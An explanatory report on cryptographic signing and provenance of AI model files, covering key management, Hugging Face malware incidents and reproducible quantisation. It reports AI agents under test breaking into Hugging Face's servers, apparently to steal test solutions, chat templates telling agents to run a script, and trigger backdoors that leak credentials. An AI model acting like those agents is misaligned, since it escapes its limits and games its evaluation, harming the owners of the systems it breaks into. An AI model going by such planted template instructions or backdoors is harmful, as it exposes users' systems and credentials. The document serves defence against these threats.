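A publisher should also keep separate keys for separate purposes. If NVIDIA used one key for drivers and models, a thief who stole it from the driver team could sign models too, and revoking the key would invalidate the signatures on both. Test builds need their own key because many more people and machines can usually request signatures on them. Separate keys help only if verifiers enforce the separation, so the hospital engineer should reject a model signed with NVIDIA's driver key, even if the signature is valid.

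Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, which limits how many files one theft affects. The publisher can sign the new public key with the old private key, so that existing users can check it without needing another trusted channel. This works only while the old key is safe, because a thief who has it can sign a fake "new NVIDIA key" just as convincingly. Many organisations therefore keep a separate root key offline and use it only to approve working keys.

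Revocation is a public declaration that nobody should trust a key or certificate any longer. It protects only verifiers who check for it. A hospital computer with no internet connection will keep accepting a stolen key until somebody brings it an updated revocation list.

The publisher should destroy the private key at the end of the key's life. Verifiers need only the public key to check old signatures, so an expired private key has no legitimate use. NVIDIA still had one of its private keys more than seven years after the certificate expired.

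### Signatures made before and after a theft

Revoking a certificate outright would invalidate every genuine signature under it. A publisher can avoid this by revoking the certificate from a stated date, if verifiers can tell which signatures were made before that date. They cannot rely on the date in the file, because whoever holds the key can write any date there.

A trusted timestamp shows that a signature existed by a certain time, though the publisher may have made it earlier. The publisher signs a file and sends a digest of the signature to an independent timestamp authority. The authority adds the current time to the digest, signs the two together and returns the result. It never receives the file. For IBM's models, Sigstore's public log serves this purpose.

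In a hypothetical example, a publisher has a certificate valid throughout 2026. A thief copies the private key on 3 March. The publisher discovers the theft on 20 March and revokes the certificate with effect from 3 March.

| File | Who signed it, and when | Trusted timestamp | Verifier's decision after 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Publisher, 10 February | 10 February | Accept |
| Model B | Publisher, 10 February | None | Reject |
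| Model C | Publisher, 12 March | 12 March | Reject |
| Model D | Thief, 15 March | 15 March | Reject |
| Model E | Thief, 15 March, with a false date of 10 February | None | Reject |

The verifier can't distinguish B from E, so she has to reject both. She also rejects C, which is genuine, because the thief could have obtained a timestamp just as early. The publisher has to check B and C against its own records and sign them again with a new key. Anyone who checked model D between 15 and 20 March accepted it, and the timestamp can't undo that.

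If the publisher wrongly concluded that the theft happened on 18 March and set the revocation date to match, model D would stay valid. When the logs don't show when the theft happened, the safe revocation date is the last date on which the publisher is sure that nobody else had the key, even though this means re-signing more files.

NVIDIA's stolen keys would have been nearly useless if Windows had required trusted timestamps for the older certificates too. Both certificates had expired by 2018, and no honest timestamp authority would have backdated a signature made in 2022. However, Windows would then also have rejected old drivers whose makers had never obtained a timestamp.

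### Splitting a key among several people

A publisher can also prevent any single employee from signing alone. In *k*-of-*n* signing, at least *k* of *n* people must take part. The simple way is to give each person a key and have verifiers count the valid signatures, as with the five people who protect Sigstore's top-level keys. Threshold signing instead splits one private key into shares and produces one ordinary signature.

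Take a 2-of-3 scheme with a private key of 7, and keep only the remainder after dividing every result by 13. (Real schemes use numbers of about 77 digits.) A dealer picks a random number, say 4, and gives the three holders the values of

f(x) = 7 + 4x

at x = 1, 2 and 3. Their shares are 11, 2 and 6. Two points determine a straight line, so any two holders know enough to find f(0), which is the key. One share alone is consistent with all thirteen possible keys. Holders 1 and 3 would multiply their shares by 8 and 6, weights that depend only on which holders take part. The sum is 8 × 11 + 6 × 6 = 124, which leaves a remainder of 7.

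The holders shouldn't actually do this, because whoever saw the result could then sign alone. In Schnorr-type signatures, a family that includes Ed25519, the signer computes

z = r + c · s

where *s* is the private key, *r* is a one-time random number, and *c* is a hash that depends on the message. The holders can compute their parts separately. If *c* is 5, holder 1 contributes 5 × 8 × 11 and holder 3 contributes 5 × 6 × 6. Each leaves a remainder of 11, and together they leave 9. So does 5 × 7, the value that the whole key would give. Each holder also adds a random number to hide the share, and *r* is the sum of these numbers. The dealer must erase the key afterwards, or the holders can use a protocol that creates the shares without a dealer.

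The engineer checks the result like any other signature. She learns that the publisher's key signed the file but not which employees took part, and the publisher's security team can't tell either. If a backdoored model turns up with a valid signature, any two of the three holders could have signed it, and each holder can blame the other two. The publisher therefore needs a protected log of who contributed to each signature. If it wants outsiders to see who approved a release, separate signatures are better, although they reveal the employees' public keys and force verifiers to keep up with staff changes.

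Splitting the key protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen laptop. A 3-of-5 scheme also still works after two holders lose their shares. Splitting the key would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because all the holders could have approved the compromised release in good faith.

### How developers on GitHub look after their keys

Few companies publish how they manage signing keys, but GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, shows its users' public keys and signatures. In *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*, Shittu, Sadik and colleagues (2026) followed 71,694 developers through 874,198 repositories and 16.1 million commits, which are recorded changes to a project's files. They took blocks of accounts at regular intervals across GitHub's whole range of account numbers and kept the accounts with at least one public commit. Earlier studies had sampled projects,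 so they couldn't show whether a developer who signed commits in one project also signed them in others.

Of these developers, 89% had at least one signed commit, but this figure overstates how common it is for developers to sign their own work, because GitHub automatically uses its own key to sign most changes that people make through its website.

| | Made on GitHub's website | Made elsewhere |
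|---|---|---|
| Share of all commits | 20.6% | 79.4% |
| Share that carry a signature | 96.4% | 5.2% |
| Share of those signatures that GitHub could verify | 99.9% | 87.5% |

Excluding commits made on GitHub's website, only 5.9% of developers had ever signed a commit. GitHub signs the website commits itself and gives them the same "Verified" badge as commits signed by developers, although its signature shows only that somebody used the account. An intruder who took over the account could get the badge by making changes on the website.

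Of the developers' own signatures that failed verification, 74% failed because no GitHub account listed the key. Most of these developers had probably made a key and signed with it but never uploaded the public half.

Shittu and colleagues also examined 208,546 public keys. Only 2.8% had an expiry date, partly because SSH keys, a common type, generally can't have one. Of the 3,096 keys that had expired, 99.8% had not been revoked. The NVIDIA case shows why this might matter, although an expired key is dangerous only if a verifier still accepts it.

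Their claim that developers replace keys only after the keys expire is weaker. They counted a key as replaced if its owner added another within 30 days before or after the expiry date. They found replacements for 15.8% of expired keys but only 0.1% of unexpired ones. But that window opens only 30 days before a key expires, so almost no unexpired key could have counted. The figure for expired keys also combines replacements made before the expiry date with those made after it. Still, the low total suggests that few people rotate their keys on schedule.

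They also report that 28% of key owners have at least one "dead" key, rising to 53% for accounts over ten years old. Dead keys include any unrevoked key that is more than two years old and has no expiry date. Newer accounts are unlikely to have such keys, so the definition explains part of the increase with age.

These percentages don't apply to companies that publish models, because the sample includes many hobby projects and no private repositories, where an employer may enforce signing. Publishers may also have less to sign, perhaps a dozen models a year released through one controlled process, compared with the hundreds of commits a developer may make on several computers. Shittu and colleagues found that the developers who always signed made far fewer commits than the rest, which is mildly encouraging for publishers.

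Model hubs that sign on behalf of their users do have the same problem as GitHub's badge, because such a signature depends on the hub's account security. Unregistered keys are also a problem for models, since an engineer who can't find the publisher's public key can't check a model's signature. And a company, like an individual, can neglect an old key unless it makes somebody responsible for retiring it.

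### Moving to quantum-resistant signatures

Careful storage won't protect an RSA or elliptic-curve key from a large quantum computer. NIST has approved three kinds of replacement. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, and so do the stateful schemes LMS and XMSS.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Number of signatures per key |
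|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (not quantum-resistant) | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA, largest version | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA, largest signature | 64 bytes | 49,856 bytes | No practical limit |
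| LMS, a typical small version | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | 1,024 |

Even the largest of these signatures is tiny compared with a model, so a publisher can choose a scheme based on security and convenience. SLH-DSA is slow to sign with, but it relies on the most cautious assumption, that its hash function is secure, and every signature scheme in common use already depends on a hash function.

A key in a stateful scheme can sign only a limited number of times because it is a bundle of one-time keys. To sign a digest byte with the value *v*, the signer hashes a secret *v* times and publishes the result. The verifier hashes that result another 255 − *v* times and compares the outcome with the public key. An attacker can hash the published result further to sign a larger byte, but he can't reverse the hash to sign a smaller one. The signer also signs a checksum that gets smaller as the bytes get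 larger, so an attacker who raised a byte would have to reverse a hash in the checksum. If the signer uses the same one-time key for two different digests, the attacker can start from the less-hashed of the two results for each byte and may be able to forge a signature for a third digest.

The signer must therefore keep a reliable count of the one-time keys it has used. A publisher with a dozen releases a year wouldn't run out of 1,024 keys for decades. The main danger is that a technician restores the signing machine from an old backup, which resets the counter and causes the machine to reuse keys. For this reason, NIST requires the hardware for these schemes to block export of the private key. SLH-DSA needs no counter because it has so many keys to choose from that harmful reuse is extremely unlikely, but this makes its signatures larger.

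Old algorithms can stay in use long after better ones appear. Shittu and colleagues found 5,594 commits signed with DSA, which NIST no longer approves for new signatures, and GitHub accepted 98.5% of them. Five developers made three quarters of these signatures, so some of those developers were probably using outdated software. During a changeover, a publisher can attach both an old and a new signature to each model. The engineer must then require the new signature, because an attacker who can forge the old one would leave the new one out.

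People also need to be able to trust a signature from 2026 when they check it much later. Suppose a developer signs a safety case with ECDSA in 2026, and a court examines it in 2045, when quantum computers can break ECDSA. Anyone with such a computer could have forged a different safety case and dated it 2026. An ordinary timestamp won't prove the date if the timestamp authority also used ECDSA or RSA, because a forger could fake that too.

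The developer can sign the document again with ML-DSA before that happens, but by then the company may have closed or no longer endorse the document. An archive can protect the document without the developer's help. In 2032, say, it could obtain a quantum-resistant timestamp over the safety case, the original signature and the certificates needed to check it. The court could then see that the signature existed in 2032. If nobody could forge ECDSA at that time, the signature is still good evidence that the developer's key signed the document. The archive would have to repeat this before the 2032 algorithm became weak, and it should compute a fresh digest of the whole file each time in case the old hash function has also weakened.

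## Fake and altered models on Hugging Face

Careful key storage helps only users who check signatures and know whose key to expect. Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and upload a model, and users often have little besides the account's name to judge where the model came from. In 2026, an impostor posed as OpenAI on the site, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and a researcher reported malicious models that the uploaders had prepared themselves.

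### The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. The genuine repository was openai/privacy-filter, and a fake one was named Open-OSS/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). The fake name may have seemed plausible because OpenAI had called earlier open models gpt-oss.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the security company found the copy on 7 May. The attacker had reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's model card, but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

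By then the repository was first on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatically generated patterns. The download count doesn't show how many people ran the script.

Suppose OpenAI had signed the genuine files. The result of a check would have depended on what the attacker put in the fake repository and whose signature the user expected:

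| Signature in the fake repository | What the user checks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | OpenAI's signature | Nothing to check, so the user is safe only if she refuses unsigned models |
| The attacker's | OpenAI's signature | Failure |
| The attacker's | Whichever signer the fake page names | Success |
| OpenAI's, copied along with its files | OpenAI's signature, with no extra files allowed | Failure, because the script is not on the signed list |
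| OpenAI's, copied along with its files | OpenAI's signature, ignoring unlisted files | Success, and the script is still in the folder |

A user who knew that OpenAI publishes under the account name "openai" could have spotted the fake without cryptography. That check depends on Hugging Face being reliable and OpenAI's account there being secure. A signature would still protect the user if somebody took over the account or she got the files from another site.

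The attacker gave the malware-fetching function a name that suggested it verified checksums. A user who skimmed the script could have mistaken the function for a safety check, which is one more reason to verify checksums with a tool she already has.

The script also fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository. A signed manifest covers only the files in the folder. Even when the publisher is honest, the signature on a loading script doesn't cover any code the script downloads when it runs.

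HiddenLayer found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account. One was named after a DeepSeek model, so a user could at least have looked for DeepSeek's signature. The other five were named as models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Third parties make many GGUF conversions, and the original developer usually hasn't signed them.

### The July breach and the files on the server

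From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking problems broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. When it first disclosed the breach, it didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI revealed its models' involvement on 21 July (Fortune, 2026).

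Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Anyone who could write to Hugging Face's systems might have replaced a popular model for thousands of users, but the disclosure reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (applications that run on the site). The company also said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean.

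The assurance about packages is stronger than the one about models, because verifying a package requires comparing it with a trustworthy copy or rebuilding it, whereas a lack of evidence that models were altered could also mean that the records are incomplete. Hugging Face didn't explain in the statement how it had examined the models. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later reported finding no unauthorised commit or published package, but warns that this doesn't prove the intruder had no write access.

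Users of IBM's Granite models didn't have to settle this question. IBM's login service and signing tool are outside Hugging Face, so an intruder on Hugging Face could replace the weights but couldn't sign them as IBM. A user who downloaded the model on 14 July could check the signature to confirm that IBM had signed the files. An intruder could still have deleted the signature or put back an older signed release.

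A user who had a copy or digest of an unsigned model from before 9 July could compare it with the current files. Somebody who first downloaded the model that weekend had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation, because an intruder could also have replaced any digest on the model's page.

Signatures that the hub makes for its users, as in Kaggle's prototype, would have been weaker evidence here. The agents obtained credentials for several internal services, and one of those might have been able to request signatures.

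Signatures would not have kept the agents out. They got in through a malicious dataset that could run code because of how Hugging Face's own software processed it. The agents could have signed that dataset with their own account, and a valid signature from a stranger does not make the code safe to run.

### Malicious models from their own authors

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models from two uploaders, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The article is one researcher's account and also presents a tool for detecting such files.

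One uploader, Mir2k, had published two models with a remote-control program for Windows hidden in a part of the file that model software never reads. At first, nothing in the models would start the program. On 26 November, Mir2k rewrote the models' chat templates so that their output would include a request for users to run a command that would unpack and start it. The other uploader's templates contained an instruction, activated by a trigger phrase, for any AI agent using the model to download and run a script.

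The "2400+ victims" in the title is too strong. Düzgün himself points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Mir2k changed the templates only a day before the download count, so most downloads of those two models were probably of the earlier version. Even with the later version, a user had to run the command.

Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this doesn't measure how common malicious models are. The count leaves out repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake Privacy Filter. The detection tool checks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so it would miss a backdoor in the weights.

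If Mir2k had signed both versions of a model, both signatures would have been valid and would have correctly identified Mir2k as the publisher. A user who had decided in advance to expect Mir2k's key, and who did everything else right, would still have accepted the malware.

| Check | Version with the hidden program | Later version with the new template |
|---|---|---|
| Signature under Mir2k's key | Success | Success |
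| Comparison with a digest from the user's first download | Success | Failure |
| Digest of the weights alone | Success | Success |
| Search for bytes beyond the end of the model data | Failure | Failure |

The recorded digest reveals the changed template but not the program, because the program was in the file from the start. Only the search for extra bytes finds the program, and that search needs no key. Düzgün notes that the standard loader for safetensors, another common format, rejects any file whose declared contents don't fill it exactly. This rule prevents this kind of hiding no matter who signed the file.

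Düzgün's tool can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden bytes, leaving the weights unchanged. The rebuilt file has a different digest, so a signature on the original no longer matches it. A user who wants to both verify the file's origin and remove the hidden bytes should check the publisher's signature first, then clean the file and record its new digest.

A signature would at least have tied both versions to one signer, whom other users could then block, but Mir2k could open another account. A hospital is therefore better off with an identity policy that lists the publishers it accepts than with a rule that requires only a valid signature.

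An uploader can also change a repository while somebody is downloading it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) describes flaws that Zafran Security found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for loading models. The library was supposed to refuse code from a repository unless the user had allowed it. It checked for such code in one request and loaded the files in another, about 0.3 seconds later. An uploader could insert code between the two requests and remove it afterwards.

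In a version released on 1 May, Hugging Face moved the safety check to the point where the code loads. A user can also prevent a switch between requests by checking a local copy against a signed manifest and loading the model from that copy. But Zafran found that one of the flaws bypassed the safeguard when the library loaded a local copy, so the user also needed the repaired library.

### How many models carry signatures

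Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared Hugging Face with three registries for ordinary software. They listed 559,517 Hugging Face models published up to the end of 2023. They kept only models with at least five commits, so they could follow changes over time, and dropped those that required users to accept terms of access, which left 128,338 models.

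They then measured how many of the signatures in each registry were good:

| Registry | Position on signing | Good signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub (containers) | Built-in signing tool | 100% |
| Maven Central (Java) | Signatures required since 2005 | 68.5% |
| PyPI (Python) | Discouraged PGP signatures from 2018, deprecated them in 2023 | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face (models) | No stated position | 20.2% |

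The Hugging Face figure is the share of signatures that were good, about one in five. It doesn't measure how many models were signed. Schorlemmer and colleagues say an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues found a low signing rate for models, comparable to those of npm and PyPI. On those two registries, no more than 0.5% of packages had published signed releases on GitHub.

A bad signature on Hugging Face doesn't imply tampering. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as good if the website marked it as verified, which requires the site to have the signer's public key. Docker Hub got a perfect score partly because its tool doesn't let anyone upload a bad signature.

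These figures are out of date, since Hugging Face had nearly six times as many models by November 2026 as it had in the study's list. More recently, Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) says that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance about a model's origin, but this isn't a count. A useful count would involve finding signature files like IBM's model.sig and testing how many are valid under the publisher's known identity.

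Schorlemmer and colleagues found that a registry's rules strongly affected how many maintainers signed, while well-known attacks had no visible effect. They assumed that maintainers behave similarly on all four registries, which is doubtful for Hugging Face because it hosts so many experiments and hobby projects. Still, Maven requires signatures and nearly all of its maintainers sign, which suggests that a requirement works. If the pattern holds, the events of 2026 will lead to few new signatures unless Hugging Face changes its rules or tools.

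New ownership might change how Hugging Face authenticates models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is expected to acquire Hugging Face. NVIDIA already signs the models in its own catalogue and calls itself the first major model hub to offer cryptographic signing for hosted models.

### A signed commit is not a signed model

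Schorlemmer and colleagues counted signatures on commits, not on model files. In their view, such a signature shows only that a change is authentic. Technically it covers more, because the record git signs includes a digest of the whole folder, with each large file represented by its own digest. But people who sign a commit usually mean to approve only the change they made.

Suppose a model's repository has three commits:

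1. The publisher uploads the weights and signs the commit.
2. An intruder with a stolen access token replaces the weights, without a signature.
3. The publisher corrects a spelling mistake in the model card and signs the commit.

The publisher's valid signature on the latest commit now covers a digest that includes the intruder's weights, so anyone who checks only that commit will accept them. The unsigned change is still visible in the full history, but many repositories mix signed and unsigned commits for innocent reasons.

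| | Signed commit | Signed manifest of the model's files |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer normally means to approve | One change | The complete release |
| Who can check it | Mainly Hugging Face, if it doesn't publish users' keys | Anyone who knows the publisher's certificate or account |
| After someone copies the files to a mirror | Lost, unless they copy the git history too | Still usable, if they copy the signature file |
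| After an intruder takes over the hub | The site could show a false "verified" mark | An altered model still fails the user's own check |

At the time of the 2024 study, Hugging Face didn't make its users' public keys available. Schorlemmer and colleagues found few of them on public key servers and had to rely on the website's own marks to tell whether signatures were valid. If the site still withheld the keys in July 2026, most users couldn't have used signed commits to check its statement about the breach, because they would have had to rely on the same site to verify the signatures.

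### Establishing provenance before testing behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. Microsoft announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the guidance's advice to "establish provenance before behavior". An organisation should use a signature to confirm that it has the file the developer published, and only then test what the model does. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk.

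The guidance explains that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that retraining, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without making it worse at its tasks. The hospital engineer might test such a copy on medical questions, get good answers, and conclude that she has the original.

Tests are even less likely to expose a backdoor that activates only on a trigger. Suppose the trigger is a random string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion of these, so a tester who tries a million of them has about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it.

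The security company ProjectDiscovery showed that such backdoors are cheap to make. Using a public dataset and a rented GPU, it altered Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that the model handed over a project's credentials when it ran as a coding agent and encountered its trigger. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

If the original developer has signed the model, a signature check detects both kinds of alteration. The engineer doesn't have to guess the trigger, and an attacker can't avoid detection by changing only a few parameters. This is a strong reason to check provenance first.

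The same check will pass if the backdoor was in the model before the developer signed it. Researchers at F5 Labs, whom Help Net Security also quotes, point out that most developers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data, and that users have no guarantee the training was sound. A signature helps the engineer work out who could have planted a backdoor, but she still has to decide whether to trust the developer.

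The advice about unsigned models is sensible, but it is easy to follow on paper without changing anything in practice. A hospital that uses many models from Hugging Face may record the same open risk for most of them and run them anyway. Recording the risk is useful if it has consequences, such as requiring staff to record a digest at the first download and forbidding them to give the model access to patient records.

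Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend controls that stay in place after the checks, such as restricting what a model can access and having people oversee it. These work whether or not the publisher is honest. ProjectDiscovery's altered model could leak credentials only because it ran where it could read them.

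## Quantised copies of signed models

The model the hospital engineer has checked may be too big for her computer. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 14 GB, and her graphics card may have only 8 GB of memory. A volunteer on Hugging Face offers a 4.4 GB GGUF copy of the same model. The volunteer has quantised it, which means storing its weights at lower precision, here about five bits each.

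The signature check fails for the quantised copy because its bytes differ from those the developer signed. It would also fail if the volunteer who made the copy had planted a backdoor, so the failure doesn't show whether the volunteer did an honest job.

The simplest remedy is for the developer to make the popular quantised copies and sign them too. Otherwise, the engineer can check the original's signature, quantise the model herself, and record the digest of the result. The usual software can quantise a model on an ordinary processor, so she doesn't need a bigger graphics card. But many people download a copy that someone else has quantised.

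### What the converter's signature shows

The volunteer could sign the copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains why this isn't enough. The signature shows who made the copy, but a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored one. The developer and the converter have signed different files, and neither signature connects the two. The converter can add a signed statement that the copy came from the developer's weights, but the engineer would have to trust the converter.

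An outsider can test that statement by repeating the conversion. If she starts from the weights the developer signed, follows the same steps, and gets a file with the same digest, she knows the converter didn't secretly add anything. Software projects call this a reproducible build. Debian's own tests reproduce over 96% of the packages in a recent release. But two honest people can follow the same published steps to quantise a model and still get different bytes.

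### How a compiler setting changes the stored weights

Most GGUF files come from llama.cpp, an open-source program for converting and running models. It divides the weights into small blocks. For each block it stores a scale *s*, and for each weight *w* a small integer code *q*, chosen so that *s* × *q* is close to *w*. (Some formats also store an offset.) In many formats, the program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error:

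E(s) = Σ mᵢ (wᵢ − s · qᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is the importance of weight i. The converter can estimate it by running the original model on sample text and saving the results in a calibration file, known as an importance matrix or imatrix.

Adding up these errors takes a long series of multiplications and additions. A processor can round after each multiplication and again after the addition, or do both operations in one step and round once. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, chooses the method according to a setting called floating-point contraction.

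Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits and every weight is equally important. It has already tried a scale of 1.8 for a block and found a total error of 2.0. Now it tries 1.9. The other weights in the block have a combined error of 1.1, and the last weight is 0.92. Dividing 0.92 by 1.9 gives 0.48, which rounds to a code of 0, so the error for this weight is 0.92.

| | Rounding twice | Rounding once |
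|---|---|---|
| 0.92 squared | 0.8464, rounded to 0.85 | 0.8464 |
| Add the earlier 1.1 | 1.95, rounded to 2.0 | 1.9464, rounded to 1.9 |
| Is this less than 2.0? | No | Yes |
| Scale stored for the block | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Code stored for the last weight | 1 | 0 |

Both computers followed the same instructions on the same weights but stored different bytes. Real computers keep about seven digits, so such mismatches are much rarer and usually matter less. In a 4-bit copy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and Tsai found that the setting changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by about a hundredth of the standard deviation of the surrounding weights.

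They quantised that model into four formats on an arm64 Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer. Repeating a conversion on the same machine always produced the same file. But three of the four formats differed between the machines, because the compiler on the Apple machine uses the one-step method by default and the standard x86 build doesn't. Only Q8_0, an 8-bit format that involves no search for a scale, matched. When they turned contraction off, all four matched.

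Turning the setting off barely reduces quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. That difference is about the size of its standard error, so it may be zero, but Liu and Tsai measured it for only one model and one format. Another developer had already traced the problem to this setting and proposed the change to llama.cpp in July 2026. The proposal was still open in September.

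### What 198 popular repositories disclosed

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. From each they chose one file, preferably in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, and downloaded only its header. They also searched the model cards. Their protocol required a repository to disclose everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion without guessing:

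- the source weights
- the version of the conversion program
- the calibration file, if the converter used one
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the contraction setting

| What the repository disclosed | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any calibration file, counting weights published by the base model it names | 148 |
| Source weights and any calibration file, with a full-precision GGUF in the repository itself | 111 |
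| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| Everything the protocol required | 0 |

The zero was almost inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Publishers could have described it on the model card, but Liu and Tsai found only one card that listed even some of the build settings. They acknowledge that the score measures disclosure and doesn't show that the files are impossible to reproduce. An outsider can try several likely environments, and if one produces the same digest, that proves the copy was made from the signed model.

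Without a record of the conversion environment, a user who fails to reproduce the quantised copy can't tell whether the converter altered the model or she never tried the right environment. A dishonest converter can always claim the latter.

The figure of 148 is an upper limit. If a repository contains a fine-tuned model and names its parent, the count treats the parent's weights as the source, although the converter quantised the fine-tuned weights. The count also treats a file with no trace of a calibration file as made without one, but llama.cpp has an option to leave that information out.

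### Rebuilding eight files

To find out what was missing in practice, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 files from four of the repositories, eight files in all. All four repositories belong to the uploader bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each contains a full-precision GGUF, the calibration file and the name of the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai compared each tensor (an array of model weights) in the rebuilt files with its published counterpart. They excluded the file headers from the comparison because llama.cpp writes file paths from the converter's computer into them.

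| Published file | Tensors | Matches on x86 from the model card alone | Matches on x86 with the recipe | Matches on arm64 with the recipe and contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
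| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | Not needed | 339, recipe not needed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | Not needed | 141, recipe not needed |

With only the information on the model cards, one of the eight files matched completely. Two missing inputs, the per-tensor recipe (a list of the format used for each tensor) and the contraction setting, explained most of the failures. In the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had kept some tensors at 32 bits and stored others at five, six or eight, rather than using the standard mix of formats that the label "Q4_K_M" suggests. Even with the recipe, the Apple computer's default build matched only 193 of the 335 tensors in the smallest model's Q4_K_M file. With contraction turned off, it matched all 335.

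With both inputs, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on arm64. In two of the arm64 failures, only one tensor differed. It contained all-zero blocks, which the two processors store using different codes that both decode to zero. The two versions would therefore behave identically but have different digests.

The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B didn't match on either machine. Bartowski had made it with an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the processor of the computer it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of machine, compiler and setting, and the best matched about half the tensors. Without bartowski's exact environment, they can't say whether this file is faithful.

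The quantisation recipe is easier to recover than the build environment, because each file's header lists the format of every tensor. Rebuilding from those lists on x86 reproduced all 23 quantised versions of the smallest Qwen3.5 model, none of which had matched when rebuilt from the format's name alone. For a 4-bit copy of IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.2, using the list raised the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363.

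They had less success reproducing the calibration file. For the smallest Qwen3.5 model, they ran the original model on the sample text linked from bartowski's model card. The resulting file had the same structure as the published one, but all 186 sets of importance values differed, typically by only about 5 parts in 100,000. Even these small differences changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors when they used the new file for the conversion. A converter therefore has to publish the calibration file itself, because the sample text is not enough to reproduce it exactly.

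All these tests started from bartowski's full-precision GGUF, not the developer's released files. If the developer signed its files, someone also has to show that the full-precision GGUF came from those files. Liu and Tsai tested that earlier step for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and reproduced it exactly. This is encouraging, though all the quantised files they rebuilt came from one uploader and one program.

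### A signed manifest of the inputs

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest of what went into the conversion. NVIDIA's manifest lists the digests of the released files, while this one would contain:

- the digest of the source weights
- the recipe for each tensor
- the digest of the calibration file
- the llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and build settings
- the tokeniser, chat template and other parts of the file that aren't weights

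Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion, sign reports of whether the result matched, and publish them in a transparency log like Sigstore's. The engineer would check those reports instead of doing the conversion herself. She would have to trust that at least one rebuilder did the work honestly, but would no longer have to trust the converter about the quantisation step.

Rebuilding only a random sample of the file would be cheaper. If a converter has altered m of a model's N blocks, a rebuilder who checks k random blocks will find at least one altered block with a probability of roughly

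1 − e^(−km/N)

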